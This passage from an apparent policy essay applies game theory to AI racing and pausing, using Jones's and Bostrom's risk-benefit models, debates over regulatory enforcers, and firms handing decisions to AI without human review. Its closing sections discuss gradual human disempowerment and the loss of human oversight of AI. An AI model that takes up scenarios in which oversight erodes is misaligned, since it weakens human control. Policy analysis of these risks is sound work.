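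Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, took up the idea in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no single government or shared view of what to do, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession, either to AI or to humans enhanced by it, is inevitable, and that people can choose to be proud of these successors as they would be of their children.

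Most of this is a forecast, and the first step assumes away the possibility at issue here, that humanity could act together, for example through a treaty. The advice to be proud is the part that changes the payoffs. Someone who fully accepts it sees little difference between a future in which humans keep control of AI and one in which AI replaces them. D is then close to W, and evidence of danger matters no more than it did when D was 0.

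Not every successionist goes so far. Dan Faggella, an AI researcher and podcaster, uses the phrase "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would want it to determine the future of life. He opposes an arms race and favours international coordination, because a race might produce a successor with no moral value. So successionism leads to Deadlock mainly among people who would accept almost any successor.

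### What growth is worth

Someone with ordinary values can oppose delay because it postpones AI's benefits. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made this argument among others in an essay of 30 November 2026, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI undesirable partly because "there are great benefits to AI" and partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Of these two reasons, only the benefits would still favor building AI if every state agreed to stop.

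How much risk is worth taking depends on what the benefits are. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs faster economic growth against the risk of human extinction. In the simpler of his two models, society chooses how many years to use an advanced AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by 10%, about five times the usual American growth rate, and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the numbers for that chance to show how the trade-off works.

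A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, or about six times average yearly consumption, which is about $40,000. If the yearly risk is 1%, one more year of AI has an expected cost of 6% of consumption (1% of six) and a gain of 10%, so society should continue. As people grow richer, their lives become worth more relative to their consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected cost then equals the 10% gain. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected cost is 12% from the start, so society should not use the AI at all.

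How soon the stopping point comes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more dollar. When γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. At a yearly risk of 1%, Jones gets these results:

| γ | Years of use | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
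|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If γ is 1, then society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards. If γ is 2, it should accept only a one-in-twenty-five chance, because wellbeing has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. Suppose being dead is 0 on a scale of wellbeing and an average American's life today is 6. With γ at 2, no amount of consumption can raise wellbeing above 7, so even an enormous increase in wealth adds at most one point, while extinction takes away six.

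In the second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI and faces the whole risk at that moment. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. In some cases AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
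| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, even unlimited consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. Going from 6 to 7 at once would justify about 14%, but ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves the advantage. Longer lives justify a much higher risk, because extra years of life do not lose value as extra dollars do, and they are in the same units as the years extinction would take away.

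The type of an actor who reasons like this depends on what it expects AI to deliver. Suppose γ is 2 and the estimated risk is 15%. If AI brings only wealth, the actor should prefer that nobody build it. If AI also doubles lifespans, the actor should want it built even without rivals, and would refuse a permanent ban. Standard economic studies mostly use values of γ above 1, so the prospect of cures is a far better reason to take a large risk than the prospect of wealth. Jones also notes that poorer people have more to gain from extra consumption, which should make them more willing than the rich to take the risk.

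### Surgery for a fatal condition

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, has since made a detailed case for longer lives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and without some great change the rest will die too. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

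In the simplest case, the choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

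The 97% figure is easy to misuse because it depends on assumptions that the rest of the paper relaxes. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. If people instead discount future years at 3% a year, the break-even risk falls from 97% to about 44%, since most of the 1,400 years are far away. Bostrom also points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them on the spot, even though the average outcome would be no worse than if they declined.

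The most important assumption is that nobody can wait. Bostrom's next model allows a delay during which safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let p be the risk of launching at a given moment, and s the rate at which research is reducing it. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile when

s × p > m₀(1 − p) − m₁.

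The left side is the speed at which the risk is falling. The right side is roughly the chance of dying in the coming year and so missing a launch that would have gone well. Rearranging gives the risk at which waiting should stop:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

The faster safety research reduces the risk, the less risk people should accept. With no safety progress, the threshold is the 97% from the simplest version. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, s is about 0.105 and people should wait until the risk is down to 18.6%. If it removes half each year, they should wait until the risk is down to 3.4%.

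The table gives the years of life an average person can expect at two starting levels of risk, assuming research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Launch | Risk of 20% at the start | Risk of 50% at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,120 | 700 |
| In 5 years | 1,094 | 875 |
| In 10 years | 1,023 | 909 |
| In 20 years | 844 | 813 |
| In 50 years | 429 | 429 |
| Never | 40 | 40 |

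For example, if the risk starts at 50% and the launch is in 10 years, the risk will have fallen to 17.4% by then, and an average person has a 78% chance of still being alive. Multiplying 0.78 by 0.826 and by 1,400 gives about 900 years, and the years before the launch add about 9. The best wait in this column is 9.4 years, which adds about 210 years of life compared with launching now. In the other column, the best wait is only eight months and adds less than one year.

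These figures are averages over people whose interests differ. At the same rate of safety progress, someone with 10 years left to live should want a launch once the risk is below about 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to about 13%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier.

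### Racing, or a short delay?

In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is between zero and a few years, which gives little support to either a long halt or racing to the very end. Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time before AGI exists from the time between its creation and its full release. Researchers would probably learn most just after AGI exists, when they could test the real system and use it to help with the work, so a pause of months or a few years is worth most then. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development followed by a slower release.

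Suppose the risk is 20% when AGI first exists, and a year of testing would halve it. Releasing it at once gives an average person 1,120 expected years of life, and waiting the year gives 1,230. Refusing the pause would therefore lose 110 expected years per person. Deaths during that year would not justify refusing, because the 1,230 figure already accounts for them.

An actor who accepts the cost-of-delay argument may therefore be Deadlock-type about a permanent ban or a long pause starting today. In several of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan involves reaching AGI sooner than would happen by default. The same actor is closer to assurance-type about a short pause before release. It prefers a joint pause to a joint race (R > P), and if it cares only about lives saved, it gains nothing by launching ahead of a rival that is willing to wait, so it also prefers a joint pause to racing alone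 (R > T). It would need another motive, such as profit or power, to break the pause.

Competition makes this late pause hard to carry out. Bostrom would prefer that a leading developer spend some of its lead on safety, but adds that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only months long. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, calls a similar plan for leading companies dangerous and worth preparing only in case a global pause fails. *AI pause: the case for ASAP* argues that nobody can stop at the exact moment when stopping becomes important, because stopping takes time. If so, a developer that plans to go fast now and pause later could pause too late for it to help.

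Many of the benefits might arrive without superintelligence. In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that his plan would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and let companies keep selling their existing models. Hendrycks says that the leading companies other than Google have few people working on healthcare, and that some have one or none. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, likewise argues that specialised models can save lives without the dangers of more general ones.

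If they are right, a pause would lead to fewer deaths than Bostrom's main figures imply. Bostrom agrees in principle that if people were confident age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than 10 years does now. But he doubts that anything short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world. No narrow system has yet come close to stopping ageing, so Ralston's argument is a stronger reply to the case for racing to cure particular diseases than to the case for racing to live 1,400 years.

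### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's calculation also leaves out the later generations that extinction would prevent from living. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that a second analysis, aimed at reducing the risk of extinction, would have made the paper too long. When a reader predicted in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that people would quote it as support for acceleration, Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people are one part of ethics to examine separately, and that they may not be the right standard overall. In *Full speed ahead* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless treats the paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

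Including future people can reverse the answer. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction could be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because so many people might live in the future. On that view, whether AI launches in 10 years or 50 hardly matters, and nearly any reduction in risk is worth waiting for. An actor who held this view would welcome a long joint pause if it made AI safer and did not become permanent.

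Jones found that when AI brings only wealth, giving future people nearly full weight lowers the acceptable risk, from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2 and unlimited consumption. When AI also doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, mainly because every later generation lives longer too. Jones held the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths also make the population grow faster for ever, but longer lives also justify a large risk in a simpler example without that feature. If a fixed number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population doubles, and someone who adds up everybody's wellbeing would accept a 50% risk of extinction in exchange.

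This result depends on the choice being now or never. If safer AI could provide the same longer lives 30 years later, a person who gave future generations full weight would wait, because 30 years is a tiny part of the future at stake. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk is as low as it can get. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include a pause. In corrected code from August 2025, the best pause is longer than zero for some settings.

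The people who decide may not take such a long view. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that gambles with a few per cent risk of disaster could be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier ones. Better safety techniques might not reduce the danger if they led such actors to launch earlier. A company leader in poor health could be a Deadlock-type actor simply because they want to survive, without any ideology or dislike of regulation.

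### Would a pause ever end?

Someone who favours a short delay may still oppose one if they fear it will become permanent. In the last example, a one-year pause raised life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,230, but a permanent pause would leave it at 40. The pause is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of its becoming permanent is below about 9%. For a 10-year pause starting from a risk of 50%, the limit is about 24%. So two people can agree about the danger of AI and the value of longer lives but disagree about a pause because they expect different political outcomes.

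*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that a pause in AI development would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period of little funding, and that starting again would be difficult. It attributes AI progress to steadily improving computer chips and the recent surge of investment. That investment depends on momentum, and investors are easily scared off. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

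On 10 November, in *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI risk researcher Katja Grace (2026) wrote that the risk of AI development not restarting for an extremely long time after a pause is low. Grace compared people who worry about this to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they never get warm again. Grace argued that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. Grace also objected to the assumption that today's society must make the decision itself because later societies will be less able to act.

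Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, cites the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit as precedents for a long ban, and doubts that governments will lift them while they can still enforce them. But armies and companies have very little to gain from cloning people and a great deal to gain from advanced AI, so the pressure to lift a ban on AI would be much stronger. Bostrom makes a similar point about competition but worries more about a single body with worldwide control over timing. Such a body might keep postponing the launch, since the risk would always look slightly too high on the day and the people in charge might always be healthy enough to wait.

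Grace's view seems more plausible for a pause of a few years. The argument from investment shows that a restart could be slow, but chips would keep improving, making a restart cheaper each year. That suggests a delay of perhaps decades at worst, which is still a serious loss. If the initial risk is 20%, launching in 20 years instead of now lowers people's life expectancy from 1,120 years to 844, but if the initial risk is 50%, the same delay raises it from 700 years to 813.

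The design of the pause affects the odds too. When one developer pauses alone, the pause ends as soon as a competitor catches up. A tightly enforced worldwide ban leaves no competitor to end it. Alexander describes a plan for a global pause that would ideally last for decades, and one version includes measures to "fortify" it so that it can continue indefinitely. A person who wants superintelligence within their own lifetime could reasonably refuse that version but accept a two-year pause with a fixed end date.

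## Why do some people reject a slowdown because of who would enforce it?

Restraint, which in this section means slowing or pausing AI development, requires somebody to decide how fast is too fast, inspect developers and punish those who cheat. Someone may fear that enforcer more than the race itself, and so reject a treaty or law that would bring the slower pace they want. An end date for the restraint reassures people only if they trust the enforcer to keep to it.

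### The cost of an enforcer

Suppose a person values a joint slowdown at R = 3 and a race at P = 2, but expects the enforcer to do harm that reduces the slowdown's value by h. The enforced slowdown is then worth R − h, so the person prefers the race whenever h is greater than R − P = 1. For example, if h is 1.5, the enforced slowdown is worth 1.5, which is less than the race's value of 2.

If the same person values racing alone at 2.5 and holding back alone at 0, their favourite outcome without an enforcer is for everyone to slow down. Harm from the enforcer can still give them Deadlock preferences:

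| Harm from the enforcer (h) | T | R − h | P | S | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | Deadlock |

The expected harm, h, is the chance that the enforcer goes wrong multiplied by the damage it would then do. A 30% chance of damage worth 5 gives an h of 1.5. A law that halved the chance would lower h to 0.75, and the person would then prefer the slowdown. Someone who wants speed for its own sake already ranks P above R, so they would reject the slowdown even if the enforcer were harmless.

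Racing can do some of the same harm. Katzke and Futerman argued that a race concentrates power inside the winning country. If the person expects that to lower the race's value by 0.8, the race is worth 1.2, and the enforced slowdown is again the better option, at 1.5. Whether distrust of an enforcer is a reason to race therefore also depends on who would hold power after the race.

### Rules that suit the biggest companies

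Regulatory capture happens when companies steer a regulator to their own advantage, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Marc Andreessen complained about it long before the current argument over AI. In *How 'Regulatory Capture' Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers*, Andreessen (2014) gave the example of Utah's attempt to ban the start-up Zenefits. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) compared the AI debate to Prohibition, when Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers wanted the ban because it was good for business. In his comparison, the Baptists are people who honestly fear an AI disaster, and the bootleggers are company heads who would profit from rules that keep competitors out. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," he said on a podcast that Fortune (2023) reported. He argued that rules would force every AI company to employ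 "fleets of lawyers", which a start-up can hardly afford.

David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Dario Amodei replied to such criticism in August 2026 by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most capable models. Such exemptions answer most of the complaint about start-ups. They do less for a company that has just grown past the threshold, or for one that publishes its models for anyone to download and so cannot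 withdraw a model that later fails a test.

There is little evidence on whether AI rules have in fact favoured large firms. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* says that established AI companies often write the rules themselves, but that does not show who gains from them. Kahn argues by analogy that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation, but concedes that big chains probably find it easier to comply. Large firms also do not all behave as the theory predicts, and powerful people in the industry evidently disagree about whether rules would help them. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that some technology billionaires persuaded President Trump to back off an order on AI in May 2026.

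Sacks objects only to some kinds of slowdown. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he told the two companies in September 2026 that they were free to agree not to build superintelligence. But he rejected suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and he rejected replacing product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do, with an approval process. Under liability, no official has to approve a model in advance, so there is less regulatory power for companies to capture. However, liability applies only after the harm is done, and a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

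Antitrust law is an obstacle to a voluntary slowdown, since competitors who agree to produce less may be breaking it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes this worry inside the leading companies. An article in Lawfare calls a coordinated pause possibly the industry's most valuable safety measure, but also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. A company that slowed down alone to avoid the problem would risk getting S, the payoff for holding back while rivals race. As a compromise, companies in the United States can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. ProMarket suggests doing this for joint work on AI security, so that companies can't use safety to hide a cartel. This might meet Sacks' objection to a blanket waiver, because officials would judge one agreement at a time.

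### Rules that the companies write

Some people who want strong rules also fear regulatory capture. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on developers to improve AI more slowly, and acknowledged that Anthropic is accused of regulatory capture because it supports regulation. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, common rules for companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China.

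Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei compares the evaluators who would check AI companies to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it. Karpf has also seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at about $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn as much from the same funders are not independent, and that those who earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking. He expects the evaluators' relationship with the company to resemble the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor Arthur Andersen.

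A better design could deal with part of this. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed that companies hire evaluators with no financial ties to them, with a system of ratings and assignments to stop companies from picking the most lenient. Another model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Lawfare, the main features of such bodies are compulsory membership, industry funding, and a government agency that can direct or veto what they do. If fees were compulsory, a company could not punish a critical evaluator by cutting off its money. Evaluators could still hope for a job at the company, though a ban on moving there for some years might prevent that.

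Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also proposed a standards body that the leading companies would pay for. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, according to Fortune (2026). Karpf would probably still object that the head of an AI company wrote the plan. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already be much tougher on AI companies.

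In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves
- pacing the frontier as a whole

Putting these into law would answer Karpf's point that monitoring fails without government force, but a company head would still have written their first draft.

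Other critics distrust private ownership. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for public ownership of the two companies' products. A government takeover would lower h for people who fear private companies but raise it for people who fear the state.

### Power with no outside

Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, fears a single world government more than any other kind of state. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, he reasoned roughly as follows. Stopping a dangerous technology everywhere takes effective world government and very effective policing. For AI, the police would have to monitor "every keystroke everywhere". A government able to do this would have no rival to check it, and its subjects could not escape it by moving. People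 would accept it only if they were frightened enough, so someone who wanted such power would talk constantly about the end of the world.

Thiel puts this in religious terms, as a choice between Armageddon and the Antichrist, and thinks people should worry more about the Antichrist because hardly anyone does. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale quotes him calling one-world governance the "default political solution" to existential risks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reports that a July 2026 essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe casts the Antichrist as a well-meaning administrator who talks of safety. In that account, AI safety campaigners unwittingly help build what a future world ruler would need, including treaties and AI moratoriums.

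Thiel's fear that stopping AI would lead to monitoring every keystroke is a much better reason to reject a permanent worldwide ban than to reject a two-year pause on the largest training runs. As long as training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, inspectors can enforce a short pause by watching large data centres and ignoring nearly everyone else. But Anthropic expects the computing power needed for dangerous models to fall, according to The Decoder, so a ban lasting decades would have to cover smaller and smaller computers.

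Better rules may do nothing to persuade Thiel. If the danger is an attractive, competent administrator whom people willingly obey, then a fairer and better-run agency is more dangerous than a bad one. Lichtenberg complains that this view leaves no form of AI regulation open to good-faith discussion, and notes that the people Thiel's theory treats as dangerous are the ones who would regulate his investments. That conflict of interest is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't refute the theory. Thiel also told the Hoover Institution that it is "even more dangerous" not to develop such technologies, because politics turns nasty when economies stop growing. This would give him a reason to refuse a long halt even if nobody had to enforce it.

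Supporters of open models, which anyone can download and run, have a more ordinary version of the same fear. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a dispute over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Sacks has said that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". He and others worry that if officials decide who may release a model, a few companies and the state will end up controlling the technology together. According to Kahn, Amodei responds that open models disperse power only partly, because training and running them still takes a lot of computing power. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models.

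Governments also have power over AI without a formal approval system. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more people access to its model Mythos. In June 2026 the administration briefly restricted foreign access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5. Someone who fears state control should count such interventions against racing too. A published law that courts can review might give officials less freedom than private requests do.

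### Slow regulators and permanent ones

A regulator can also do harm by being bad at its job. Sacks calls the agency he expects "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for queues, and predicts that models would wait a long time for testing and approval. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he also described a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", in which voluntary standards would later become compulsory.

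FINRA's history supports him on the second point. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes how the government took power from the securities industry's private regulators. A 1934 law let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC later in the 1930s, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. In 1975, after problems with self-regulation, Congress gave the SEC more power over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. The Cato Institute considers some of this growth in government power justified. It says the same would probably happen again, because American courts let private bodies help regulate only if public officials keep the final say. The more power a private AI regulator had to block models, the more closely the government would have to supervise it.

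The institute proposes dividing the work among competing private evaluators, each under an existing federal agency. One might test for cyber risks and another for biological risks. The agencies would decide whether to punish a company or block a model, subject to fixed deadlines and court review. This arrangement could shorten the queues, but evaluators may be lenient to win business, so the institute wants a common minimum standard.

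An expiry date deals more directly with the fear that regulation would become permanent. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy, in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), proposes that any compulsory system end after five years unless Congress votes to renew it. Suppose the harm of 1.5 in the earlier example would build up evenly over twenty years of bad regulation. Five years would then cause 0.375 of harm. Even if Congress had a 50% chance of renewing a bad system each time, the expected harm over the twenty years would be about 0.7, which is low enough for the person to prefer the slowdown. It would rise above 1 only if the chance of renewal were more than about 73%.

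Hoefer also warns that an AI regulator could start with only a handful of members, while FINRA has more than 3,200, so the members should not decide which companies the rules cover. Expiry dates work when voters can replace the legislators who would renew the law. They offer much less protection against a world body powerful enough to ignore them, so they would not satisfy Thiel.

### When only the honest slow down

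People who would trust an enforcer's intentions may still doubt that it could restrain developers in other countries. Sacks argues that an approval process would put the United States at a disadvantage because China would not adopt the same limits. He made a similar case in July 2026 after the release of Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

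A law that slows only American companies would make the United States hold back alone (payoff S). Any country that would rather race alongside its rivals than hold back alone (P > S) would refuse that, including one willing to slow down if China did. So Sacks' objection to such a law doesn't show what he would think of a treaty that bound both countries.

The disadvantage may also be smaller than he suggests. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that China is catching up but denies that American regulation is the cause, and suggests working with China. Kahn points out that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) rejects the idea that a country becomes more secure by dropping safety rules to stay ahead. That argument is persuasive for precautions that protect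 a country whatever its rivals do, such as guarding models against theft, but less so for a long pause, during which a country could lose its lead.

With a treaty, the problem is undetected cheating. Suppose the other side cheats with probability c, and ignore harm from the enforcer for now. If a slowdown that both sides keep is worth R = 3 and being cheated is worth S = 0, the treaty is worth 3(1 − c), which is more than the race's 2 only if c is below one third. If falling behind would be disastrous, so that S is −10, c must be below about 8%. The people who most fear losing would gain a lot from a treaty that worked, but they also need the best inspection.

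Inspection brings back the fear of power, since inspectors who can find more can also do more harm. The figures here are invented, but they show how the two fears pull against each other:

| Inspection | Chance of cheating | Harm from the enforcer | Value of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30% | 0.2 | 1.90 |
| Moderate | 15% | 0.4 | 2.15 |
| Intrusive | 5% | 0.9 | 1.95 |

The race is worth 2, so this person would accept only moderate inspection. Someone who expected twice as much harm from the enforcer at every level would accept none of the three. Checking large data centres without reading what people do on them would help with both problems, because it would catch cheats while giving inspectors less power. No method will rule out cheating completely, so people who won't accept any risk of falling behind would still refuse.

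### Another offer might get another answer

Exemptions, independent funding, court review and expiry dates could ease much of the fear of capture and clumsy regulation, and good inspection could ease much of the fear of cheating. But no design would remove the fear of a body strong enough to stop AI everywhere, because it would have the strength needed to impose a permanent worldwide ban.

Karpf rejects rules written by the companies but wants the government to regulate them. Sacks rejects a government approval process but accepts a voluntary slowdown, product liability and "addressing risks in a targeted way". Each refusal shows that R − h is below P for the institution on offer, but not that R itself is below P, so each could still accept a different institution with a smaller h.

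Sacks might still prefer a race to any binding slowdown. He told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was becoming "a panic", so he may see little benefit in slowing down, no matter who enforces it. He also loses nothing by telling the companies that they may slow down if he expects them not to. An accelerationist who values speed for its own sake would reject a slowdown even if the enforcer were perfectly trustworthy.

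## When would an actor hand its decisions to AI even if no competitor did?

Companies and governments can also compete by handing AI the decisions that people now make. Full delegation means that no human can review or reverse what the AI decides, and restraint means keeping a human who can. A firm under competitive pressure may delegate fully even though it would gladly keep people in charge if its rivals had to do the same. Another firm may prefer to delegate even if no rival does, because AI is cheaper or faster, because its decisions seem wiser or fairer, or because managers would rather not be responsible. Requiring every firm to keep human reviewers would help the first firm and hurt the second.

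### The price of a reviewer

Suppose two firms each decide whether to keep people reviewing an AI system's decisions. Review costs a firm 5. A firm that delegates, by going without reviewers, saves that money but suffers the errors reviewers would have caught. If only one firm delegates, it gains 3 from being ahead and the other loses 3. T, R, P and S mean the same as before, with delegating in place of racing.

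| Cost of errors | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −3 | −5 | −6 | −8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 1 | −5 | −2 | −8 | Deadlock |

The firms delegate in both cases. When errors cost 6, each ends up 1 worse off than if both had kept their reviewers, so they would sign an agreement to keep them. When errors cost 2, each ends up 3 better off, so they would refuse to sign. As with racing, a firm in either game would delegate even if its rival did not, so its willingness to do so is not enough to show which game it is in.

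A firm will delegate whatever its rival does if errors cost less than 8, the price of review plus the advantage over the rival. It prefers that both delegate only if errors cost less than 5, the price of review alone. If errors cost more than 8, each firm keeps its human reviewers even without an agreement. If better AI lowered the cost of errors from 9 to 6, the firms would go from keeping reviewers to a prisoner's dilemma. A further drop to 2 would put them in Deadlock.

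The advantage of 3 disappears when all competitors delegate, so they would want to delegate together if the harm from errors is less than 5. An office with no rivals would delegate under the same condition, so its choice is evidence about what competitors would jointly prefer. The evidence is imperfect for armies, because two automated armies might provoke each other and make their errors more harmful than either army's would be alone.

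Some people value control for its own sake. If keeping the final say is worth 4 to a manager, review lowers the manager's payoff by only 1 on net. If errors lower it by 2, R (both sides keep review) is −1 and P (both hand over decisions) is −2, so the Deadlock becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

A firm can also hand decisions to AI in practice while formally keeping a human reviewer. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. A manager who approves options that an AI system chose and described may have only formal authority.

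Competitive pressure can be hard to see from outside. In the formal model from *Cognitive Debt* (2026), anyone whose output falls below the average is penalized. In equilibrium everyone keeps up, so nobody is penalized, but the threat still leads them to use more AI than is good for them as a group. An observer of such an industry would find no firm that had suffered for leaving decisions to people, and might wrongly conclude that the firms delegated to AI because they preferred to.

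### Losing influence a little at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how delegation could cost humanity its influence without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well today because people vote and choose what to buy, and because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the work instead, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less leverage over institutions. AI may also be better than people at pursuing goals that institutions already reward and that harm the public. Problems can spread from one institution to another, for instance when companies use their wealth to influence laws. In the end, people might permanently lose the ability to shape their future or even to secure what they need to live.

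Competition is a large part of this argument, because a company or state that keeps people in jobs AI could do faster and more cheaply may lose to one that does not. But Kulveit and colleagues also give governments motives that need no rival, including more efficient administration and tighter control over the population. Their central claim is that institutions treat people well partly because they need them, and institutions would lose that reason whatever made them stop needing people. Competition matters most for whether anyone can reverse the change, since a company that brings its people back while rivals do not gets S.

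Free choices could also produce a result that everyone regrets. Imagine 100 towns that do not compete with one another. Each saves 3 by delegating its decisions, but every delegation makes institutions slightly harder for people to challenge, so each town loses 0.05. A town delegates because its saving of 3 exceeds the 0.05 it loses from its own delegation. Once all the towns have delegated, each has saved 3 and lost 5. They are in a prisoner's dilemma with 100 players and no rivalry. If each delegation made every town lose only 0.02, each would save 3 and lose 2, and they would be in a Deadlock.

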